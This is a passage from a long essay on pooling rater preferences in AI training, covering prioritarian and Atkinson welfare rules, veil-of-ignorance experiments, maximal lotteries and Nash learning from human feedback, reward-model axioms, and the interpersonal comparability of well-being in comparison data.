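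Gains to Ann can be measured against a fixed loss for Bob, a fall from 36 to 25. A tiny gain to Ann is too small to make up for this loss. If some larger gain is more than enough, continuity guarantees that a gain in between exactly balances it. For example, Ann might have to rise from 16 to 25. If she starts at 25, she has to reach 36, because anonymity makes Ann at 36 and Bob at 25 exactly as good as Ann at 25 and Bob at 36. If she starts at 36, she might have to reach 49. In this example, the steps between 16, 25, 36 and 49 have equal moral importance, so the four levels can be scored 0, 1, 2 and 3.

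Separability ensures that these scores don't depend on using Bob as the yardstick. Suppose Ann's step from 16 to 25 also balances some loss for Carol. Bob's loss and Carol's loss are then equally bad. By separability, that comparison doesn't depend on Ann's level, so the two losses remain equally bad after she moves up to 25. Her next step balances Bob's loss, so it balances Carol's too. Everyone's gains and losses therefore fit on one scale of moral importance, and an outcome's rank depends only on the total number of steps. As the steps get smaller, the scores approach a continuous function g. Anonymity makes g the same for everybody, and Pareto makes it increasing.

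Pigou–Dalton determines the shape of g. In the example, the steps are 9, 11 and 13 units wide, so a unit counts for less the higher up it falls, and g is the square root minus 4. Pigou–Dalton rules out steps of equal width, because g would then be a straight line and a transfer without loss would make things neither better nor worse, as utilitarians believe. It also rules out steps that get narrower, because such a transfer would then make things worse.

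Utilitarians accept the other four conditions. They can replace Pigou–Dalton with the principle that in any conflict between two people, the one with more at stake should win, and equal stakes make a tie. According to the encyclopedia, this principle leads to the utilitarian sum just as surely as Pigou–Dalton leads to a prioritarian one.

Adler argues for Pigou–Dalton by comparing people's claims. Suppose a transfer takes 3 units of well-being from Iris and gives them to Juan, who is still worse off than Iris afterwards. Iris has a claim against the transfer and Juan has a claim in its favour. Their stakes are equal, so if how well off people are affects the strength of their claims at all, Juan's is stronger. Utilitarians have to deny that it does. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler argues that a ranking built only on individuals' gains and losses satisfies Pareto, anonymity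 and, "plausibly", Pigou–Dalton. The hedge is fair, since a convinced utilitarian can accept that denial.

### Equality, the worst off, and money

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, believe that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. This exposes them to the levelling-down objection. If every sighted person went blind, the inequality between the sighted and the blind would disappear, so an egalitarian must regard the change as an improvement in one respect. Most egalitarians also care about well-being and would call the change terrible overall, but the objection is that it isn't good in any respect. Prioritarians agree, because the change benefits nobody.

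The philosopher Larry Temkin replies that the objection assumes an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now whose life would be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child with a happy life. Waiting seems better, although the first child would not exist to benefit from it. Prioritarians can answer that levelling down still looks pointless to people who reject the assumption. Levelling down is also a problem in machine learning. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) criticises measures of fairness that consider only equality. It gives a case in which these measures exclude a decision rule that makes almost everyone much better off and leaves one person less than 2 per cent worse off.

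Egalitarians and prioritarians can nevertheless agree on rankings and differ only in their reasons. A theorem reported in the encyclopedia shows that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. In the basic ten-person case, with γ = 1, response A has a total of 684 and a penalty of about 108, while response B has a total of 680 and a penalty of about 74. B therefore ranks higher, 606 to 576, as it does on the geometric mean.

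Some egalitarian rankings violate separability, so how they rank two options can depend on people whom neither option affects. One such rule multiplies the lowest of three levels by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, and adds the results. The encyclopedia applies it to a choice that would move Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick is unaffected. If Rick is at 70, the score rises from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, it falls from 230 to 228. Rick could live on another planet or have died in ancient Egypt, and it is hard to see why his level should decide what happens to Able and Baker. Separability also lets developers compare two responses without knowing anything about the people whom neither response affects.

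Leximin, which adds a tie-breaking rule to maximin, violates continuity. In the encyclopedia's example, everyone in a group has a serious chronic illness, and one of them, Darsh, also gets tension headaches and so is slightly worse off than the others. A pill could either cure everyone else of the illness or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill no matter how many people it could have cured. A prioritarian with any fixed g would cure the others if there were enough of them. Writing on AI often conflates prioritarianism with maximin. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), for example, treats "Prioritarianism/Maximin" as a single principle that requires maximizing the lowest utility.

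People also confuse priority with the diminishing value of money. *The Equality Objection* explains that this diminishing value already leads utilitarians to favour many transfers from rich to poor. If £1,000 adds 5 units to the well-being of someone at level 20 and 1 unit for someone at level 80, a utilitarian counts the poorer person's gain as five times the richer person's. A prioritarian with γ = 1 also gives each unit four times as much weight at level 20 as at level 80, so the poorer person's gain counts twenty times as much.

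The difference between utilitarian and prioritarian pooling matters most when the better-off person has more to gain. Suppose a technical answer would add 3 units for a user at level 80, and a plainer one would add 1 unit for a user at level 20. The utilitarian chooses the technical answer, and the prioritarian with γ = 1 chooses the plainer one. Parfit points out that the diminishing value of money is an empirical generalisation with exceptions, whereas the diminishing moral importance of well-being is a moral claim and has none.

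### How much well-being a transfer may lose

The five conditions require g to be concave but do not determine how concave. *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (Adler, 2013) calls the transfers in the Pigou–Dalton principle "non-leaky", meaning that the recipient gains exactly what the other person loses. Transfers that leak show how strong a given priority to the worse off is. If a person at level 80 gives up 10 units, the stronger the priority, the fewer units a person at level 20 has to receive for the transfer to be worthwhile.

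With γ = 1, the transfer breaks even when the product of the two people's levels stays the same. That product starts at 80 × 20 = 1,600. When the first person falls from 80 to 70, the second must rise from 20 to 1,600/70, or about 22.86. The second person therefore needs to receive only 2.86 of the 10 units, and the other 71 per cent can be lost.

With γ = 2, the sum of the reciprocals must stay at its starting value of 1/80 + 1/20 = 0.0625. Taking 10 units from the first person lowers their level to 70 and makes their reciprocal 1/70, or 0.0143. The second person's reciprocal must then be 0.0482, which corresponds to a level of about 20.74. Only 0.74 of the 10 units has to reach the second person, so up to 93 per cent of the transfer may be lost.

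| Taken from the person at 80 | Must reach the person at 20 (γ = 1) | May be lost | Must reach the person at 20 (γ = 2) | May be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.25 | 75% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 10 units | 2.86 | 71% | 0.74 | 93% |
| 30 units | 12.00 | 60% | 3.53 | 88% |

A prioritarian accepts a smaller proportional loss on larger transfers because they bring the two people closer together. A utilitarian accepts no loss. Under maximin, the transfer is justified if the person at 20 gains anything.

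Some readers will find a loss of 93 per cent absurd and conclude that γ should be well below 2. But an Atkinson rule gives Nagel's answer about Parfit's two children only if γ is above about 1.9. At γ = 1, it favours moving the family to the suburb, as utilitarianism does. Parfit warned that the figures suggest a precision that such comparisons lack, so this one case is a poor basis for calibrating a rule. But it does show that a person's intuitions about different cases can imply quite different degrees of priority.

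The answers also depend on where the scale's zero is set. Adler and Treich stress that the Atkinson formula requires a ratio scale, meaning one with a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every level would put the two people at 180 and 120, and a small transfer at γ = 1 could then lose only a third of its value, instead of three quarters, before it stopped being an improvement.

### Why a developer might want priority

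Pooled training can repeatedly harm the same people. Suppose a developer settles many small questions about how a model behaves for the ten people, eight at level 80 and two at level 20. Each time, the majority's preferred answer raises the well-being of each of the eight by 0.2 and lowers that of each of the two by 0.6. The vote is always 8 to 2 and total well-being rises by 0.4, so every change passes under both majority voting and the utilitarian sum. After 33 changes, the two people are close to zero.

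Even a very weak priority for the worse off would stop this. Under an Atkinson rule with γ = 0.15, the first 13 changes pass and the fourteenth fails, because by then the two people have fallen to 12.2 and the eight have risen to 82.6. The protection gets stronger as losses accumulate, if the developer tracks people's levels from one decision to the next.

However, a prioritarian rule does not protect every minority that a model serves badly. Well-paid specialists may get poor answers to questions that matter a great deal to them, yet the rule gives their losses less weight than the losses of people who are worse off. A developer who wants the model to serve every group equally well needs a different rule, such as a minimum standard of quality for each group.

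The philosopher Iason Gabriel reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he asks what principles people would choose for AI behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, not knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. He suggests that they would lean towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles. In a strong version of this view, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

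### What people choose behind the veil

Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues at DeepMind then tested what people actually choose in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees on separate fields, for a bonus that rose with the harvest. Trees were much denser on some fields than on others. The other three members were bots, although participants in four of the studies believed the bots were human.

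Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the group's harvest. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players on dense fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get (the veil), and the rest chose afterwards. The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged between these two sets of participants. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share who chose to help the disadvantaged from 50 to 72 per cent.

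| Study | Design | People analysed | Odds ratio, veil against no veil (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger, preregistered repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time video game, preregistered | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

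The effect appeared again in the repeat but was much smaller. The researchers then moved participants to a random new field and asked them to choose again for a hypothetical further round. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but now stood to gain by switching, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to gain by switching, 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the others kept theirs.

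Weidinger and colleagues attribute the results more to concern for fairness than to fear of ending up on a poor field. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons. Study 4 also fits this interpretation poorly, because participants favoured disadvantaged players they knew were bots. The effect was no longer significant in study 5, which omitted the phrase "most disadvantaged", and this suggests that the wording was partly responsible for the effect.

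The experiments provide little evidence about the right value of γ. Weidinger and colleagues call the first principle "prioritarian" but define it as raising the lowest outcome in the group, which is maximin. With only two options, someone who cares solely about the worst off and someone who gives them moderate priority can make the same choice. Earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues offered more options and found support for hybrid principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. The veil also doesn't always lead people to favour the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by Huang, Greene and Bazerman in which it led people to favour the greater good.

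All participants in the five studies lived in the United Kingdom. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, the researchers said they would like to see whether the results replicate in other regions and for other uses of AI.

Research outside AI is less favourable to prioritarianism. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) reviewed questionnaire studies and laboratory experiments in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* and found that a large fraction of people reject the Pigou–Dalton principle itself. People also care strongly about why some earn more than others, which the standard prioritarian formula ignores, although some variants adjust for what people deserve. And they choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than when they distribute income among others as an impartial planner. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that a majority won't necessarily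 support prioritarian policies. Developers therefore have only weak evidence for justifying a concave rule by its popularity, and a different experimental set-up could well produce a different answer.

### Objections to the weights and to the scale

Critics complain that the choice of γ is arbitrary. Parfit conceded that the priority view does not determine how much extra weight the worse off should get, and that we "must simply use our judgement". A developer could abuse this freedom by choosing whichever γ gives the result they want.

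Prioritarians can reply that γ = 0 is also a choice that utilitarians have to defend. The exact value often makes no difference. In the basic ten-person case, every γ above roughly 0.18 favours B. In the million-user case, though, the verdict changes somewhere between γ = 2 and γ = 3, and nobody has a principled way to decide between those values. A developer can at least publish the chosen γ and show which decisions depend on it.

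Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raise a different problem, about choices that affect only one person. In the encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her at level 4 if her impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 or 10, respectively. Her expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second, so for her own sake she should take the second. But a prioritarian who applies g to each possible outcome chooses the first, because the average of the square roots is 2.32 with the first and 2.29 with the second.

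Now suppose Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and there is only enough treatment for one. The levels are the same as in Anandi's case, and the same prioritarian treats Bernard. Many people agree with that verdict but not with the one about Anandi. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarians overlook the difference between trade-offs within one life and conflicts between separate people.

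Some prioritarians respond by restricting their view to conflicts between people. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Parfit proposed a mixed principle that gives weight both to how people actually end up and to their expected well-being. Applying g only to each person's expected well-being also gives Anandi the second treatment, though it creates other difficulties under risk. Others accept the original verdict because they think a benefit to Anandi is more urgent if her life goes badly. In *Empirical and Armchair Ethics* (2012), Bognar questions whether the health care surveys that Otsuka and Voorhoeve use support the starting point of their argument. For AI training, the restriction to conflicts looks like the easiest reply to accept, because developers need a pooling rule precisely where people's interests conflict.

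A more basic difficulty is what the numbers inside g measure. The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a separate view from utilitarianism. If g(w) is renamed "well-being", the prioritarian formula becomes a utilitarian sum. Prioritarians answer that the measure of well-being has to be plausible in its own right, before anyone decides how to rank outcomes.

Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, argues that prioritarians have given two incompatible accounts of how to measure well-being. "Primitivist" prioritarians rely on a basic notion of how much well-being a person has. "Technical" prioritarians use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which is derived from comparisons between gambles. Greaves concludes that the intuition about helping the worse off does not support the technical version.

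Ann's case shows why the two versions differ. For her, a certain 25 is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100, so her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility rises as much between 0 and 25 as between 25 and 100. A technical prioritarian must treat these two improvements as equal and then give extra weight to the first. But the intuition behind the priority view was about improvements that really are the same size, and it gives no reason to measure size by Ann's caution about gambles.

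Primitivists keep the intuition, but they need a way to show that one improvement in a life is twice as large as another. Greaves doubts that the ordinary notion of well-being can settle this, as discussed in the defence of Harsanyi. A developer who applies a square root to reward scores has the same problem, because the fitting process does not ensure that equal differences in score represent equal benefits.

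## The case for rules that compare no one's well-being

A pooling rule could avoid these measurement problems by not measuring well-being. Preference data record raters' choices, so some researchers would pool only those choices.

A rule that compares no one's well-being needs no common scale. If one person's well-being numbers all grew a thousandfold, or changed in any other way that kept their order, that person's preferences and the rule's result would stay the same. Developers would not have to pick a value for γ, locate the zero of the scale, or decide whether Ann's gain is larger than Bob's. But they would have no direct information about stakes, because a rater with a mild preference and a rater whose livelihood depends on the answer each contribute one choice.

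### When majorities form a cycle

The economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking. The rule had to rank A above B whenever everyone does, and to choose between A and B using only people's preferences between those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets these conditions, meaning that the collective ranking has to follow one person, whatever the others want. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual lesson is to relax the last condition and let preferences about other options matter.

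That leaves many rules, and they give different results. In an example from the same paper, 23 people rank three options, which could be three responses to a prompt.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Every rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count selects C. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then selects A. A method called ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and selects B.

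### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses instead of selecting one. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. The margin of A over B is the number of people who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. Here A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The probabilities must ensure that no response has a positive average margin against the lottery.

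In this cycle, every response has to break even exactly:

- A gains 1 whenever it meets B and loses 7 whenever it meets C, so B must be seven times as likely as C.
- B loses 1 to A and gains 3 from C, so A must be three times as likely as C.

The probabilities are therefore 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C, or about 27, 64 and 9 per cent. C also breaks even, since 7 × 3/11 equals 3 × 7/11. Any other policy is a mixture of the three responses, so it can't beat the lottery either. With more responses, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the probabilities.

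RLHF without a limit on movement would always give C, the Borda winner, which the lottery gives least often. The lottery also reacts less abruptly to small changes. Suppose one of the two raters who rank the responses C, B, A swaps C and B. RLHF would then always give B instead of C, whereas the lottery's shares for A, B and C would become 38, 54 and 8 per cent. But B's share would fall from 64 to 54 per cent because a rater moved B up, which would be awkward to explain to raters.

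Conitzer and colleagues see a case for choosing answers at random on controversial questions, because any single answer will leave out some relevant considerations. However, a maximal lottery does not give each group a share of the answers proportional to its size. If one response beats every other response by majority, the lottery always selects it, even if each majority is only 51 per cent.

Some researchers count this as an advantage. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) describe five people choosing a colour. Their rankings follow the same pattern as the earlier example with ten people and three responses. RLHF favours red, although three of the five rank blue first. The maximal lottery selects blue, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues think is clearly right. The majority's favourite also had the highest total well-being in the earlier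 example, but that may not be true of the colours. Two people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. If those two care a great deal and the other three hardly at all, red is the better compromise, but the rankings don't show how much anyone cares.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could list in a table of margins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train towards the same goal.

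Developers first fit a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They can start with a language model prompted to compare two answers, then adjust it to match human comparisons. Because the preference model doesn't score responses individually, it can represent cyclic preferences. It is also much less sensitive than a reward model to which responses the raters compared.

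Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The goal is the policy π whose worst result against any opponent π′ is as good as possible:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The two players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than a 50 per cent chance of winning. A policy that guarantees exactly 50 per cent is a Nash equilibrium strategy, which gives the method its name. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this policy is the maximal lottery.

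In one of the algorithms, Nash-MD, the current policy generates one response and a blend of the current policy and the original model generates the other. Training then updates the current policy, using the preference model's estimate as the reward. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, so the trained model only approximates the lottery.

Exact copies of a response do not disturb a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can, however small the difference. This is a practical weakness because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

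### Why counting choices can serve total welfare

Nash learning does not take welfare into account, yet it has the lowest possible distortion (the worst-case shortfall in average utility) when each rater supplies one comparison. This is because raters' mistakes reveal something about their stakes.

Suppose 51 per cent of people get utility 0.001 from response A and nothing from B, while the other 49 per cent get 1 from B and nothing from A. If everyone chooses reliably, A wins 51 per cent of comparisons and Nash learning always gives A. Average utility is then about 0.0005, compared with 0.49 if it always gave B. Suppose instead that people follow the Bradley–Terry model with η = 5, where η measures how reliably they choose. The 51 per cent now choose almost at random, while the 49 per cent almost always choose B. A wins only 26 per cent of comparisons, so Nash learning always gives B.

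Gölz and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Take a person who gets utility u from the Nash policy's response and v from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. For any u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η · (u/4 − c·v), where c = (σ(η) − ½)/η

The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers the Nash policy's response, minus 1/2. On the right, 1/4 is the logistic curve's slope at zero, and c is its average slope between 0 and η. The ratio of these two slopes sets the lower bound on distortion.

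Now average both sides over all people and responses. The left-hand average can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy that training could have reached, including the best one. The right-hand average can't be negative either, which means that

average utility of the Nash policy ≥ 4c × best achievable average utility

With η = 5, 4c is about 0.39, so the distortion is at most 1/(4c), or about 2.53. This equals the lower bound for every method. The guarantee, which RLHF lacks, holds for any original model and any limit on how far training can move it, provided the best policy is held to the same limit. It also holds regardless of how often each pair of responses appeared in the data.

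But the guarantee shrinks towards nothing as raters become more reliable. If raters are perfectly reliable, any rule that always follows a consistent majority has infinite distortion.

The guarantee also depends on comparing people's well-being, which Nash learning itself avoids. The theorem puts everyone's utilities on one scale from 0 to 1 and gives everyone the same η, so that equal stakes produce equally reliable choices. Someone who believes that such comparisons are meaningless therefore can't use the theorem to defend the method.

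A good average can also hide losses for particular groups. In the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, Nash learning raised average welfare above that of an untrained policy that served the four coffees equally often, but it lowered welfare for several groups. The worst group's distortion was 1.12 under the untrained policy and 1.28 under Nash learning. With a variant that serves different groups different mixtures of coffees, it was 1.08.

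### When a reward model overrules everyone

Supporters of choice-based rules often judge a rule by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Unanimity, about the weakest of these, requires a rule to rank one response above another if every rater prefers it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that ordinary reward learning can violate unanimity.

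They study linear reward models, which score a response as a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. To illustrate their construction, suppose the features are detail and courtesy, and that 80 per cent of raters like both but care far more about courtesy. The other 20 per cent dislike detail and don't care about courtesy.

| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1.94 |
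| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The majority ranks the first three responses P, Q, R, and the minority ranks them R, Q, P. Detail alone can fit these votes, so the best-fitting model gives detail a weight of 0.97 and courtesy a weight of 0. R′ is slightly less detailed than R and slightly more courteous. Both groups prefer R′ to R, the majority for its courtesy and the minority for its brevity, but the model scores it below R. Ge and colleagues also add near copies of P and Q so that the new comparisons hardly change the weights.

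The failure comes from requiring the reward model to score all responses with shared weights. If each response could have its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit would rank responses by Borda count, which respects unanimity. With shared weights, a tiny difference that everyone agrees on affects the fit much less than large differences that people dispute.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. For linear rewards, they establish unanimity only in an idealised case where the compared responses differ by equal amounts and in every direction equally often. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which responses to compare.

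Unanimity can also fail under majority voting. Ge and colleagues prove this for any rule that uses only the direction of each majority and has to produce a linear reward. They propose a rule that satisfies unanimity. It counts how many other responses each response beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. At each step, it takes the response with the highest count that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

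Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead penalise a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset that records each rater's answers, this produced 16 per cent fewer violations than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. This modest improvement suggests that many violations are hard to remove while the reward stays linear.

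Thousands of raters will seldom all agree, so the result may do little direct damage. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response could then be worse than another on every principle and still earn a higher reward. Nash learning would never give such a response if its preference model were exact. In practice that model also has shared parameters, so it could make similar mistakes.

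### How well voting theory fits AI training

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their pooling rule openly, with help from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They expect this to make the system fairer, improve its accuracy on factual questions, and widen public acceptance. Their argument does not depend on any particular voting rule. They also discuss who should give feedback. Developers could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the people whom a system affects elect representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them.

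In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) agree that social choice theory is useful but list several ways training differs from an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks them all. In training, the possible responses are endless and each rater sees only a few. The raters may not represent the users, and the result has to score responses that nobody has rated. Some standard axioms therefore no longer serve their purpose, such as a ban on ties, which matters little when there is no single winner.

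Other axioms must be rewritten for AI training, which can reintroduce comparisons of well-being. In an election, a Condorcet-consistent rule selects any candidate who beats every other by majority. Dai and Fleisig's version for training requires one response to score above another when raters' reward differences favour it on average. They describe this as capturing majority preference, but the average gives more weight to raters with more at stake. When the two people in the ten-person case lose 10 each, this axiom favours B, although A wins the vote by 8 to 2.

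### The ten-person case

In the ten-person case, a maximal lottery gives A every time, whether the two people at level 20 lose 6, 10 or 19 each, because the vote is always 8 to 2. RLHF with β = 1 gave B 20 per cent of the time. Even if the two always choose B and the other eight sometimes choose it by mistake, A keeps its majority as long as each of the eight chooses A more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

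Utilitarians object that this ignores most of what matters. If two people lose 19 units each, the total loss is 38, while the other eight gain only 16 between them. Prioritarians add that the two fall from 20 to 1, while the eight who benefit were already at 80. A is the worse option by the sum of square roots once the two lose more than about 3.8 each, and by the plain sum once they lose more than 8 each.

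Defenders of choice-based rules reply that nobody running the training knows how much each rater has at stake. The records contain only the votes, so any estimate of the stakes must come from the raters, who may exaggerate, or from the developer, who would be guessing about strangers. Anyone with the records can check a count of votes. If developers may override an 8 to 2 vote by claiming that the minority cares more, they can justify almost any result.

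Developers can avoid the conflict without comparing anyone's well-being if the model can recognise the two people and its answers affect only the person asking. The model can then give A to the eight and B to the two. But many choices, such as whether a model helps with a task that harms third parties, affect people who never see the answer.

Where the conflict remains, the reply that estimates of stakes are unreliable is strongest when the totals are close. With a loss of 6 each, total well-being favours A by only 4 units, so a modest error in the estimates could reverse that result. With a loss of 19 each, a developer who estimated the loss at only 9 would still be right that B has the higher total. Refusing to estimate stakes is not neutral either, because a majority vote gives the same result as assuming that all ten people have equal stakes. With a loss of 19 each, that assumption is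 wrong by a factor of more than nine.

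## Whether comparison data contain levels and units of well-being

To do better than a vote count, a developer needs to know people's levels of well-being and their stakes, and the obvious source is the comparison records. Real records are sparse, and many do not identify the rater. Suppose instead that every rater has judged every pair of responses so many times that the developer knows exactly how often each rater prefers one response to the other. If even these records lack levels or stakes, collecting more comparisons will not supply them.

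The records do reveal something about the strength of preferences. If a rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model and picks A over B with probability p, then

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) uses repeated comparisons in this way to rank AI models by their users' average utility. Comparing one rater's scores with another's is harder.

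### What each rule has to compare

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing people's rankings with well-being numbers. Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers, Kevin Roberts and other economists then worked out how much of the information in those numbers each rule uses. They asked which changes to the numbers should make no difference. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every reading by 1.8 and adds 32, which can change whether today's reading is twice yesterday's but not whether today's rise was twice yesterday's.

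The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the main classes by the changes they allow to a person's well-being number w. In the formulas, a is always positive, and a subscript i means that the value may differ between people.

- Ordinal, with no comparability: any change that keeps each person's own order. Only individual rankings have meaning.
- Cardinal, with no comparability: w becomes aᵢw + bᵢ. It makes sense to say that Ann gains twice as much from one change as from another, but not that she gains more than Bob.
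- Ordinal, with comparable levels: any change that keeps the order, provided it is the same for everyone. It makes sense to say that Ann is better off than Bob.
- Cardinal, with comparable units: w becomes aw + bᵢ. Ann's gain can exceed Bob's loss, but their levels have no common scale.
- Cardinal, with full comparability: w becomes aw + b. Both levels and stakes are comparable.
- Ratio scale, with full comparability: w becomes aw. The zero point also has meaning.

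A rule suits a class only if every change the class allows leaves the rule's ranking the same. The utilitarian ranking stays the same when a different constant bᵢ is added to each person's utility, because the constants cancel when two sums are compared. It also stays the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive factor a, because this multiplies every sum by a. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) therefore concludes that utilitarianism needs gains and losses to be comparable between people, but not levels.

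Atkinson rules with γ above 0 need more than full comparability of levels and units, because moving the zero of the well-being scale can change their ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers on rules that use only such comparability. Under several standard conditions, including Pareto, anonymity and separability, the only possible rules are leximin and, apart from how it treats ties, the utilitarian sum.

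| Rule | What it needs | Do perfect comparisons supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, maximal lottery | Each person's ranking | Yes |
| Sum of well-being | Stakes in a common unit | Only if everyone chooses with the same amount of noise |
| Maximin, leximin | Comparable levels | No |
| Nash product | A zero for each person | No |
| Other Atkinson rules with γ above 0, such as the square root | Comparable levels and stakes, and a zero | No |
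| Kolm–Pollak rules | Comparable levels and stakes, in a unit of fixed size | No |

The Nash product does not need a common unit, because doubling one person's numbers doubles the product under every option.

Perfect comparison records determine each rater's scores up to a private constant and a private unit, so they belong to the cardinal class with no comparability. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds in this class, so it applies even when we know how strongly each person prefers one response to another on that person's own scale. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way to avoid the theorem is to use information that allows comparisons between people.

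### The missing constant

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 30 to all of one rater's scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The added constant can differ between raters, and also between prompts, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. Fitting a separate reward model to each rater does not determine these constants, which depend on incidental details such as the network's starting parameters.

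In the ten-person case, eight people are at 80 under B and 82 under A, and the other two are at 20 under B and 14 under A. Subtracting 30 from the eight people's numbers and adding 30 to the other two's puts everyone at 50 under B, and puts the eight at 52 and the two at 44 under A. Moving from B to A still changes the eight people's numbers by +2 and the other two's by −6, so the ten people would produce the same comparison records.

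The utilitarian sum is still higher for A. But the sum of square roots is now also higher for A instead of B, because the eight gain a total of 1.12 in square roots and the two lose only 0.88. Giving stronger priority to the worse off offers little more protection against this reversal. With equal baselines, the Atkinson family ranks B above A only once γ exceeds about 3.4, compared with 0.18 before.

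Maximin still favours B with equal baselines, but other constants reverse this ranking as well. If the two people were at 100 under B and 94 under A, the eight would be the worst off, and they do better under A.

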